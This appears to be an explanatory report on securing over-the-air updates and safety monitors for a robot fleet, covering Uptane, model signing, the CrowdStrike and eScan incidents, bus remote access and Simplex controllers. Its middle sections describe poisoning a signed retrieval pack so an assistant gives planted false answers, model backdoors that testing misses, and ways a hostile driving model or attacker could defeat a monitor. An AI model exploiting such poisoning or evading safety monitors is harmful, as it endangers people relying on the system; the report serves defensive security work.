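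In each car, a controller called the Primary downloads updates for itself and for the other controllers, called Secondaries. The Primary must perform full verification, which means checking the signed lists from both repositories and accepting a file only if they agree. An attacker who steals only the Director's keys can therefore choose among genuine files, perhaps picking ones that don't work together, but can't introduce new software. If the stolen keys are only the Image repository's, the attacker can add malicious software but can't instruct any car to install it. The standard's threat model doesn't cover an attacker who controls both repositories.

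Some Secondaries have too little computing power for all these checks. Uptane allows them to do partial verification, in which they check the time and the Director's targets list but ignore the Image repository. Normally the Primary has already compared the two repositories. But if an attacker steals the Director's targets key and can also send messages inside the car, these Secondaries have no other signature to check that would expose a false update.

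Replacing the stolen key is difficult as well. According to Uptane's deployment guide, a controller that uses only partial verification doesn't process root lists, so it "has no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". The guide recommends putting the new root list inside a software update for the controller. But the controller would check that update with the old key, which the thief could also use to install something else first. The standard lets manufacturers add a check of the Director's root list, which solves this problem on controllers that can perform it.

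The delivery robots might have the same weakness. A fault monitor on a cheap, separate circuit board is likely to be given only partial verification, but it has to stop the robot when the driving computer goes wrong. A slightly more powerful processor that lets the monitor do full verification would probably be worth the extra cost.

### What formal analysis has found

Flaws in a protocol of this size are hard to find by reading it. In formal analysis, researchers model the protocol mathematically and use software to search for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule. The attacker in these models usually controls the whole network but can't break the cryptography.

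Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, combined two such tools and allowed for several kinds of key theft. Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, report that this analysis found all five vulnerabilities already known in Uptane and six new ones. The standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification. Because a widely used standard still had six unreported flaws about five years after its first release, any update system that has had less scrutiny should be treated with care.

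Hagen and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, who ran the attacks from a formal model as tests against a reference version of Uptane on real hardware. The defences worked, but some attacks, including freezes, became possible when the implementation skipped steps such as checking expiry dates. A carmaker can therefore follow the standard's overall design and still lose protection against some attacks by leaving out one step.

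Hagen and colleagues themselves analyzed UniSUF, a different update framework for vehicles that one of them, an engineer at Volvo Cars, had helped propose in 2021. Using a tool called ProVerif, they concluded that the design keeps secret data confidential, accepts only authentic software and resists replay attacks. They also argued, without a mechanical proof, that an update always finishes. Their model assumes that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited time, so it excludes an attacker who blocks updates permanently. The proof is good evidence about the design under those assumptions, but it doesn't cover mistakes a carmaker makes when implementing the design in software.

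### Model signing in 2026

A learned model usually comes as several files, such as its parameters and settings. Model signing protects them together. The publisher lists the hash of every file in one manifest and signs the manifest. OpenSSF Model Signing, from an industry group for open-source security, is one such scheme.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes how publishers can sign files without having to guard a private key for years. A publisher receives a certificate tied to an identity, signs the file and records the signature in a public log, which returns a signed time. A device, or a person installing the file, checks that the certificate names the expected publisher and that the file was signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore distributes its own trusted keys through TUF.

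The signed time shows when the publisher signed the model, but not whether a newer model has replaced it. To check that, the company needs an update framework's sequence numbers and expiry dates. TUF accepts any type of file, so the company could list the driving model as a target like any other software. For the document collections that some language models consult, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard, as of October 2026, that combines content origin, sequence numbers, expiry, revoked keys and installation checks, so operators have to combine them themselves.

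Model signing also does not check the model's content. A correctly signed model may have been trained on poisoned data, and files in some formats can run harmful code as soon as a program opens them. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but they cannot keep out a backdoor in the model's parameters, which are themselves numbers. If someone changes the file on the device after installation, the signature helps only if the device checks it again.

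### Eleven packs on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested both kinds of check on their offline Raspberry Pi assistant. The assistant used a "knowledge pack", a collection of documents with a search index. For each question, it searched the pack for the three most relevant passages and gave them to the model, which was supposed to answer only from them. An operator can update such an assistant by sending a new pack, without changing the model's parameters.

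The pack held 950 passages based on Wikipedia articles. Its signed manifest listed the hashes of the files, a sequence number, an expiry date, the signing key and the embedding model, which is the program that turns text into numbers for searching. The researchers compared a simple verifier, which checked the hashes and accepted a signature by any key it knew, with a layered verifier. The layered verifier also checked that the sequence number had risen, that the pack hadn't expired, that it suited the installed embedding model, and that the key named in the manifest had made the signature and was still valid. They presented 11 packs to each:

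| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
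| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Correctly signed pack with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

Excluding the valid pack and the one with false content, the simple verifier accepted six of the nine attacks and the layered verifier accepted none. This isn't surprising, because the simple verifier had no rule against any of those six. More usefully, the additional rules took almost no extra time. The simple verifier took a median of 4.53 milliseconds to check the valid pack, and the layered one took 4.55. Preparing the 950 passages for searching took the same device almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for a publisher to build the pack elsewhere and for the device only to verify it.

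The researchers included the pack that named the wrong key because their first layered verifier had a flaw. It accepted a signature by any known key, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. A thief with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key and pass both checks. The researchers found the flaw during review, corrected it and repeated all the tests.

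Both verifiers accepted the pack with false content, as the researchers expected. To make it, the researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter version of the assistant answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key. With this pack, the assistant answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave another wrong answer to one.

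Checks on the answers hardly helped. One check made the assistant decline to answer when the best passage was too different from the question. In the main experiment, this check had blocked 88% of questions on topics missing from the pack. But the false passages repeated the questions, so their average similarity was 0.80, above the cut-off of 0.50. Two further checks, for whether a retrieved passage contained or supported the answer, stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. A false passage supports the false answer, so such checks can't replace knowing whether the passage is true.

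The experiment used one device, one family of models and one English data set. The false passages made up a large part of the pack, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. They also followed a template, so a human reviewer might notice them more easily than careful forgeries. For convenience, the researchers created the signing key on the device, where a real publisher would never keep it. They also assumed without testing that an attacker couldn't reset the stored sequence number, that lists of revoked keys would arrive safely, and that a crash during installation would do no harm.

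Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area. They say they prepared the work independently of any product. They published their code and data, so others can repeat the tests.

### Why testing can miss a backdoor

The designers of these systems don't claim that the systems judge an update's content. Uptane's standard excludes malware in a trusted package from its scope, and a critic in the public discussion of *PEP 458* objected that the plan would do nothing about malicious packages published in the normal way. The company therefore has to judge the driving model before signing it, most obviously by testing it.

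Testing works well for faults that appear in ordinary driving. Suppose the company tests the model on 100,000 randomly chosen street pictures and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.00003. The company can be fairly confident that the model gets fewer than three ordinary pictures in 100,000 wrong.

The same test would probably miss a backdoor. If the trigger is a particular sticker on a lamp post, which occurs by chance in one street picture in ten million, the probability that the 100,000 test pictures include it is about 1%. Even if the sticker did appear once, the tester would probably count the error as one of the model's ordinary mistakes. But an attacker can put the sticker on any lamp post and cause the error every time.

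A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a few pictures. Without that knowledge, there are too many possible triggers to try. In a language model, a trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of a trillion (10,000³) phrases. Trying each phrase once, at 1,000 tests per second, would take about 32 years, and some backdoors might also need a particular context. A sticker can vary in shape, colour, size and position, so the possibilities are even harder to list. Automated searches for suspicious behaviour can do better than random tests, but they rely on a guess about what the trigger looks like. Releasing the model to a few robots first may not expose the backdoor either, because the attacker can keep the sticker hidden until the whole fleet has the model.

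Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend that publishers select their material carefully, record where it came from and test it against deliberate attacks before signing. For the driving model, the company could record which robot supplied each training clip and keep the clips used to train each release. If a robot later swerved at a sticker, engineers could search the clips for that sticker, find the robots that sent the matching clips, and train a replacement without those robots' data. The records wouldn't reveal an unknown trigger in advance.

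## What has happened when one channel reached a whole fleet?

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Signatures and version checks could not have prevented this, because CrowdStrike had released the file itself. Besides this one very large accident, the record contains a few confirmed intrusions into update systems and a manufacturer that kept access to machines it had already sold, though nobody is known to have misused that access.

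### A monitor that crashed the computers it protected

CrowdStrike's Falcon watches a computer for signs of an attack and can block one. Its software on each computer, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can observe almost everything the computer does, but an error there can crash the computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company updates Falcon in two ways. It ships learned models and program code with new versions of the sensor, which go through long testing. Between versions, it sends out small files of rules for recognising new kinds of attack. The company regarded these files as configuration data, not code. One of them caused the crash, and the learned models played no part in it.

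The error dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the way Windows programs exchange messages. The definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for five months, because every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that position. The sensor tried to read memory past the end of its 20-value list and crashed Windows.

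Several checks could have caught the mistake. A validation program examined the new rules, but it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st position. CrowdStrike had stress-tested one sample rule in the sensor but did not repeat the test for later rules. Microsoft's certification programme tested each version of the sensor with the rule files that existed at the time, so it could not cover a file written months later. CrowdStrike also did not release the new rules in stages, which would have confined the crash to the first group of computers.

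CrowdStrike then changed most of these steps. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the company tests every new rule. It releases each rule to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, pausing to collect data before each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports, based on the company's own analysis and an outside review, that an attacker could not have used the bug to take over a computer.

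The company had treated rule files as less dangerous than code and tested them less. A robot operator could easily do the same. If it tests each new driving model on 50 robots first but sends new temperature limits to all 10,000 fault monitors at once, one wrong limit could stop the whole fleet.

A faulty update can do more direct harm in a vehicle. Ars Technica reported that in October 2025 Jeep withdrew an over-the-air update for its Wrangler 4xe hybrids after some lost power, in some cases while moving.

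### Intruders in the update system

The clearest recent case of a hijacked update also involved a security product, the antivirus program eScan. On 20 January 2026, eScan's own update server sent malware to users, according to *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) by the security company Kaspersky. eScan's maker, MicroWorld Technologies of India, confirmed the intrusion. The company said that somebody had gained access to the configuration of a regional update server and used it to distribute a corrupt update for about two hours (The Hacker News, 2026).

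Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* reports, citing the security firm Morphisec, that the malware also altered eScan's files and settings so that the program could no longer receive updates. The channel that had delivered the malware within two hours therefore could not be used to remove it. MicroWorld produced a fix, but affected organisations had to contact the company to get it, which left the infected computers in much the same position as isolated robots waiting for a technician.

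The accounts differ on who discovered the attack. MicroWorld says it detected the attack through its own monitoring and isolated the affected servers within an hour. Kaspersky writes that MicroWorld contained the incident on 21 January, after Morphisec had informed the company. The difference matters to other operators because a false update spreads further the longer an attack lasts.

Attackers had targeted eScan's updates before. In April 2024, the security firm Avast reported that attackers had been able to intercept the updates on their way to users and replace them with malware because the files were sent unencrypted. This required a position on the network, but not access to the server.

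The number of devices that a short attack reaches also depends on how often they look for updates. If they check at evenly spread times, then

devices reached ≈ devices served × length of attack ÷ time between checks

up to the total number served. If the hypothetical company's 10,000 robots each checked once a day, a two-hour attack would reach about 830 of them. If they checked every hour, it would reach all 10,000. Frequent checks bring genuine repairs sooner, but they also leave less time to stop a false one.

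There is less public evidence for vehicles, but Kaspersky has described how an intruder could reach a whole make of car. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) summarises a security audit of a carmaker it does not name. The target was the telematics system, which exchanges data such as speed and location with the cars. The researchers worked remotely and began with a contractor's wiki, a website on which staff share notes:

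1. The wiki had a previously unknown flaw that let the researchers send commands to its database. They extracted a list of users with hashed passwords, and guessed some of the passwords because they were weak.
2. These gave them access to the contractor's system for tracking faults and tasks. It contained details of the carmaker's telematics system and a file of hashed passwords for one of its servers.
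3. A badly configured firewall had left some internal servers exposed. With a password they had already obtained, the researchers read one server's files and found another contractor's login details, which gave them full control of the telematics system.
4. They found a command for updating firmware, the built-in software of a device, and could use it to load an altered version onto a car's telematics unit. From there they reached the internal network that connects the car's controllers, and then the engine and transmission systems.

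Kaspersky says that attackers could have changed gear or switched off the engine while somebody was driving, but it doesn't claim that its researchers did this to a moving car. It also says that the flaws gave access to all of the manufacturer's connected cars. Kaspersky sells security products, and outsiders can't easily check either claim because it hasn't named the carmaker. But the account is believable, because none of the steps was unusual and weak passwords and exposed servers are common.

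Kaspersky recommended that the telematics units verify that commands are authentic, which suggests that they did not do so properly. If the units had accepted only firmware signed with a key that the carmaker kept offline, as Uptane's design allows, control of the telematics servers would not have been enough to install an altered version.

### Access that the maker keeps

A manufacturer with an over-the-air channel can reach every machine it has sold without breaking into any of them. In 2025, the Oslo public transport company Ruter examined how far such access went in two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested them in a disused mine, where the rock blocked external signals.

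Unlike the Dutch bus, the Chinese bus could receive over-the-air updates. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so nobody could watch the passengers through them. Ruter doesn't report that anyone disabled the bus through the mobile connection, and Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* notes that Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had tried to.

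The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that serves Yutong and other companies. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Such weaknesses are a reason to worry about even a trusted maker's access, because an intruder might be able to take over that access.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the systems that control the vehicle. Part of this reply is compatible with Ruter's findings, because a manufacturer may be unable to steer a bus but still able to cut its power. The same distinction probably explains why Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, said in Fortune (2025) that Norwegian advisers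 had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

Ruter says Yutong could reach the buses' battery and power controls, while Yutong says its updates don't touch vehicle control. Requiring the bus operator's approval for updates would not settle the disagreement, because approval is a safeguard only if the bus itself refuses unapproved updates. If approval is just a company procedure, Yutong or someone with its login details could skip it. Having Yutong try to disable a bus without the operator's approval would provide much better evidence than either side's statements.

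Other operators of Yutong buses don't all have the same exposure. In Britain, the Transport Secretary told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that technicians update the country's Yutong buses in a workshop or garage, not remotely. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), a summary of her letter, she considered the risk managed, based on assessments by the agency that approves vehicles for British roads. According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, British investigators had agreed by January that remote disabling was technically possible but found no evidence that it had happened. Both accounts can be true if the buses have a remote connection that technicians don't use for updates.

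The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that, according to Singapore's transport authority, its existing Yutong buses don't support over-the-air updates. So the remote channel is avoidable, and a buyer can ask for a bus without it.

In August 2025, Movia in Denmark asked the national agency for civil resilience for advice. Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a set of papers from the city of Copenhagen, reports that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had remotely disabled an electric bus. But the agency advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet. It added that this could happen with any manufacturer's components.

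Movia later commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit buses from seven Chinese and European suppliers and cars from Tesla and BYD. Yutong told The Straits Times that it had received top marks on several measures, including compliance with UN cybersecurity standards. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* adds that the Danish review documented no security gap specific to Chinese buses. Neither result resolves Ruter's concern, because a manufacturer may still be able to switch off a bus that meets the standards and is no worse than its European competitors. Hemmer-Hansen's (2026) *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* reported that Movia itself decided in late September 2026 to tighten its bus security.

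The effect of a shutdown would depend on what share of an operator's buses came from the same maker. Yutong made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses (2%), although its share may be much higher in particular towns. It made 262 of the 613 electric buses (43%) in Movia's daily service. Losing 2% of its buses would inconvenience an operator, but losing 43% at once would probably halt many of its routes.

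Operators can cut the connection, but doing so has drawbacks. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that some companies in Finland have already disconnected their Yutong buses. Johanna Wallin of Helsinki's transport authority pointed out that these buses lose remote fault diagnosis, which may affect warranty repairs. *ITS Norway mener* (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026) argues that removing a SIM card doesn't solve the security problem. Tjomsland worked on the Norwegian bus tests. Ruter chose to keep the connection but control it. The Yutong bus's critical systems have only one link to the outside world, so Ruter can block that link, or hold back updates and inspect them before they reach the bus.

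### The arithmetic of reach

A shared channel can make rare losses enormous without changing the average loss. Consider 10,000 isolated robots, each with a 0.1% chance of compromise per year, independent of the others. Compare them with 10,000 connected robots that have no individual risk but a 0.1% chance per year that an attacker takes over the shared channel and compromises them all. These figures are invented, and they give the same average:

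isolated: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 robots a year

connected: 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 10 robots a year

The isolated fleet loses between 4 and 16 robots in about 96% of years. The connected fleet loses none in 999 years out of 1,000 and all 10,000 robots in the remaining year. The standard deviation, which measures how far yearly losses typically lie from their average, is about 3 robots for the isolated fleet and 316 for the connected one.

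Each lost robot costs the company more when many are lost at once, so the choice between the two matters. A workshop that repairs 50 robots a week can deal with 10 in about a day, but 10,000 would take it almost four years, and customers would find other suppliers long before then. Over a ten-year working life, the connected fleet has about a 1% chance of such a disaster.

Dividing the fleet lowers the worst loss. Suppose the company sets up ten separate channels for 1,000 robots each, with different keys, servers and staff, and each channel has a 0.1% chance of compromise:

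| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Loss in most years | Worst loss that is at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 isolated robots | 10 | 4 to 16 | About 25 |
| Ten channels with 1,000 robots each | 10 | None | 1,000, about once a century |
| One channel with 10,000 robots | 10 | None | 10,000, about once in 1,000 years |

The first two rows assume that the compromises are independent, which is often false. Isolated robots that run the same faulty software may all fail under the same conditions, and ten channels that use the same server program may share a flaw. Engineers call this common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's customers were separate organisations with their own networks and security staff, but they shared one supplier, and their computers crashed together.

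The equal averages are also a choice made for the example. In practice, connection can lower the individual risk by bringing repairs sooner. For small risks,

average loss ≈ number of robots × (individual risk + shared risk)

If faster repairs cut each robot's own risk from 0.1% to 0.02% a year, and the channel adds a shared risk of 0.05%, the connected fleet loses an average of 7 robots a year and the isolated fleet loses 10. The connected fleet does better on average, but it has a chance of losing every robot at once, about once in 2,000 years. A company that can't survive such a loss might reasonably choose isolation despite its higher average loss.

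For most real fleets, nobody knows the shared risk well enough to use this formula with confidence. Over ten years, an event with a 0.1% yearly chance will almost certainly not appear in one company's records, and an event with a 1% yearly chance will be missing from the records of nine companies out of ten. A company therefore can't use a clean record to tell which of these two risks it faces, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

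### Which attacks become public?

The confirmed cases suggest that attackers have done more harm through update channels than through poisoned training data. The two attacks on eScan delivered working malware to users. In the Tay, VirusTotal and Gmail poisoning cases, outsiders could not tell how much the false data had changed the models.

This comparison is weak evidence about how often each kind of attack actually happens. Update channels are also far more common than systems that learn from their users' devices, so they would probably be attacked more often even if each learning system were just as vulnerable as each update channel.

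Hijacked updates are also easier to detect than poisoned data. They leave malicious files on many computers, where competing security companies can find them. Kaspersky's products detected the eScan malware on the day of the attack. Even the operator may not notice a small loss of accuracy or an untriggered backdoor from poisoned data. If there were ten attacks of each kind, and the public learned of eight hijacked updates but only one poisoned data set, hijacked updates would seem eight times as common.

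Even detected attacks may become public late or without important details. The eScan attack took place on 20 January but became public only on 29 January, when Morphisec published its findings, according to SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*. Car owners still can't tell from Kaspersky's account of its audit whether their cars were among those it covered. A company that finds poisoned examples before training can delete them and has little reason to tell anyone.

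Accidents are the hardest to hide because people notice when millions of computers crash, so CrowdStrike's error is better documented than any of the attacks. A maker's access is the easiest to hide. The Danish agency said it knew of no buses that had been disabled remotely, which is reassuring about the past, but a government or company saving such access for a crisis would have no reason to use it before then.

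## Why is a separate local monitor hard to interfere with?

CrowdStrike's Falcon and the eScan antivirus program were monitors that did damage because they accepted files from a distant server. A monitor that accepts nothing from outside can't fail this way. To interfere with a monitor remotely, an attacker needs a path to it, a way to change its behaviour, and usually some feedback, because attacks seldom work the first time.

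### Path, change and feedback

Suppose an attacker has taken over a delivery robot's driving computer by radio and wants to overheat the motors. The fault monitor cuts the motors' power above a certain temperature, so the attacker has to deal with it first.

If the monitor has an inbound link, the attacker can try to send it a higher limit or new software. Without that link, the attacker has to visit the robot, which is expensive to repeat across 10,000 robots, or influence the monitor through an input it still reads, such as a temperature sensor.

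The monitor is harder to change if its program and parameters are stored on a chip that nobody can rewrite. An attacker who gets a message through may still disturb its working memory, but a restart restores the original program and parameters. The drawback is that the company has to replace the chip to correct its own mistakes.

An attacker can interfere with a monitor indirectly through shared training data. In the experiment with household intrusion detectors described earlier, infected cameras in some homes corrupted the detector in every home, although the attacker never broke into a gateway. A monitor that doesn't learn from other devices is safe from this. But if it keeps learning from its own robot, an attacker who controls the driving computer could run the motors slightly hotter each week until the monitor accepts the heat as normal.

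An attacker who learns after each attempt whether the alarm went off can find the monitor's temperature limit much faster than one who has to guess. If there are 1,000 possible limits, each attempt can halve the range, so ten attempts are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

| Measure | Path | Way to change the monitor | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inbound link | Closes the network path, but not sensors or visits | Prevents remote replacement of software and limits | Little effect, since an outbound link may still report alarms |
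| Fixed memory | No effect | Prevents lasting changes | No effect |
| No shared training data | Closes the indirect path through other devices | Prevents poisoning by other devices | The attacker can't download the next shared model to see whether the poisoning worked |

Feedback is the hardest of the three to remove. When the monitor cuts the power, the hijacked driving computer can detect that the motors have stopped. If the robots are identical, an attacker can also steal one, experiment on it at home and apply the results to the rest.

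### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes what a protective component needs to withstand deliberate attack. Anderson was considering a computer shared by people who did not all have permission to read everything on it. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. On the delivery robot, the driving model corresponds to the program and the motors to the device.

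Anderson set three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
2. The system always invokes it, with no exceptions.
3. It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but mostly suspended this check while the operating system was working on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have avoided the exception, but with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also warned against relying on teams of hired attackers. They had succeeded against every system he knew of, and even a failed attack would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

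A learned monitor can meet the first requirement about as well as any other program, because its parameters are numbers that can be stored in fixed memory. But someone may be able to mislead it without changing those parameters. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that attackers can place specially designed patches or objects in a scene to make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

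The second requirement depends mainly on wiring. The driving computer cannot bypass the monitor if the motors' power runs through a switch that the monitor controls, but if the monitor only sends a "stop" message, a hijacked driving computer can ignore it. Timing also matters because a neural network's response time can vary. In one of Nesti and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 0.3 to almost 4 milliseconds, with a deadline of 4 milliseconds. A learned monitor therefore needs a rule for late outputs, and the safe rule is to treat them as alarms.

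The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The network in that experiment had only 769 parameters, but engineers can't necessarily analyse even a small network completely. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two ways to verify networks that certify a system as safe. One translates the network, the controlled system and the safety condition into a logical formula or a set of equations, then uses a solver to look for a violation. The other tests a grid of inputs and uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change to account for the untested inputs between them.

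Checking every point on a grid becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Four inputs with 100 values each give 100 million combinations, which a computer can check. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and no computer could check 100^10,000 combinations. Solvers avoid listing every case, but they also struggle with large networks.

Engineers must also be able to state exactly what they want to prove. They might prove that a small network always raises an alarm above 90 degrees, but not that it always recognises a worn bearing from its vibrations, because nobody has an exact definition of how every worn bearing vibrates. The company could still use a learned monitor for worn bearings, provided it can only slow or stop the robot and can't override the fixed temperature and speed limits. Its mistakes would still cause unnecessary stops or missed warnings.

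### Simplex, and a robot that has to stop in time

If the monitor overrules the driving model, another controller has to bring the robot to safety. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a design for this called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the design into a high-performance controller that needs no guarantees, a simpler controller that keeps the system stable and safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

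For the delivery robot, the simple controller only has to brake. The decision module has to start the braking early enough, so it needs the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, so the longest delay is 0.2 seconds. The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and the company wants 0.3 metres to spare.

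| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Distance at which the module must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 1.70 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.25 m | 3.15 m |

If the robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s and the driving model doesn't slow down, the module brakes at 1.7 metres and the robot stops at least 0.3 metres from the wall. This happens whether the driving model misread the picture, contains a backdoor, or came from a thief with the company's signing key.

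This calculation assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but a hostile driving model could accelerate. At 2 metres per second squared, the robot would cover 0.44 metres during the delay and reach 2.4 metres per second, then need another 1.44 metres to brake. The total is 1.88 metres, so the robot would hit the wall. The module therefore has to allow for the worst command the driving model could give before the brakes respond, which means acting at 2.18 metres.

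Nesti and colleagues discuss the same issue in an experiment in which a neural network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The safe region was harder to calculate than a stopping distance, because it depended on two angles and the speeds at which they changed. The researchers combined these four numbers, written together as x, into one index:

index = xᵀPx

P is a fixed table of numbers, chosen so that the simple controller should be able to recover the pole from any state with an index below 1. When the index reached 1, the simple controller took over. The network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1, which kept the system from switching back and forth. After a hard push, the network brought the pole close to falling, and the simple controller recovered it. A full guarantee would have required the monitor to predict the next state as well as check the current one. The researchers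 left out the prediction because the time limit was tight and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. They had no failures.

The second experiment used a rover, which is closer to a delivery robot. A neural network drove it along a corridor, with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The network ran in a part of the computer with internet access. The safety monitor and simple controller ran in a separate part without internet access, and only this part could operate the motors. It measured distances with a laser scanner and passed them to the network, but did not use the camera. As the rover approached an obstacle, this part limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

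When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack through the internet connection by doubling the driving model's speed commands, which raised the maximum from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more but finished the course, because the monitor slowed it near the walls. The researchers concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack. The simulation was good evidence that the speed limits could contain a faulty driving model, but it didn't test whether an intruder could get from one part of the computer to the other.

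Such an intruder would have to defeat the hypervisor, the program that kept the two parts separate on the rover's single chip. The researchers chose one chip to save space, weight and power. A monitor on its own circuit board, like the one assumed for the delivery robots, doesn't depend on a hypervisor but needs extra hardware.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) extends the design with Neural Simplex, which pairs a neural network with a verified controller, and with a distributed version in which each machine in a group runs its own safety check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to controllers built on large general-purpose models, and stresses that the safe controller need not be able to do everything the advanced one does. For example, a robot's brake controller doesn't need to be able to find an address.

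Simplex can also make frequent updates less dangerous. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers originally proposed the design for testing new controllers and updating control software on running systems. The robot company could send out a new driving model every month and leave the decision module unchanged for years. A bad driving model could not drive the robot into a wall, as long as the sensors and brakes work. It could still take parcels to the wrong house, because the stopping rule covers only collisions.

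### Monitors that measure power use or emissions

The robot's fault monitor reads data from the machine it protects. Some monitors need no data cable because they measure the computer's power use or electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the work it does. Malware on the computer has no ordinary way to send commands to an instrument that only measures these signals.

*WattsUpDoc* (Clark, Ransford and colleagues, 2013) used this method to detect malware on medical and industrial devices without modifying them. Hospitals often can't install antivirus software on such devices because the manufacturer forbids changes. The paper tested two devices running versions of Windows XP: a pharmacy compounder, which mixes liquids for intravenous feeding, and a computer for controlling equipment in electrical substations.

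Clark and colleagues put a small resistor in the wiring of the power outlet and recorded the voltage across it 250,000 times a second. They divided the recordings into five-second windows and trained three standard classifiers to separate normal windows from infected ones. For a more realistic test, they trained the classifiers on some malware programs, tested them on others and combined their predictions by voting.

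| Device | Accuracy, known malware | Accuracy, new malware | Infected windows detected, new malware | Normal windows wrongly flagged, new malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounder | 94% | 88.5% | 92.1% | About 26% |
| Substation computer | 99.5% | 84.9% | 80.8% | About 4% |

The last column is calculated from the published results. For every 100 infected windows from the compounder, the system flagged 92.1 correctly. Its precision of 93.5% means it also flagged about 6.4 normal windows. The overall accuracy of 88.5% implies about 24.4 normal windows for every 100 infected ones, so the system wrongly flagged about 26% of normal windows (6.4 ÷ 24.4).

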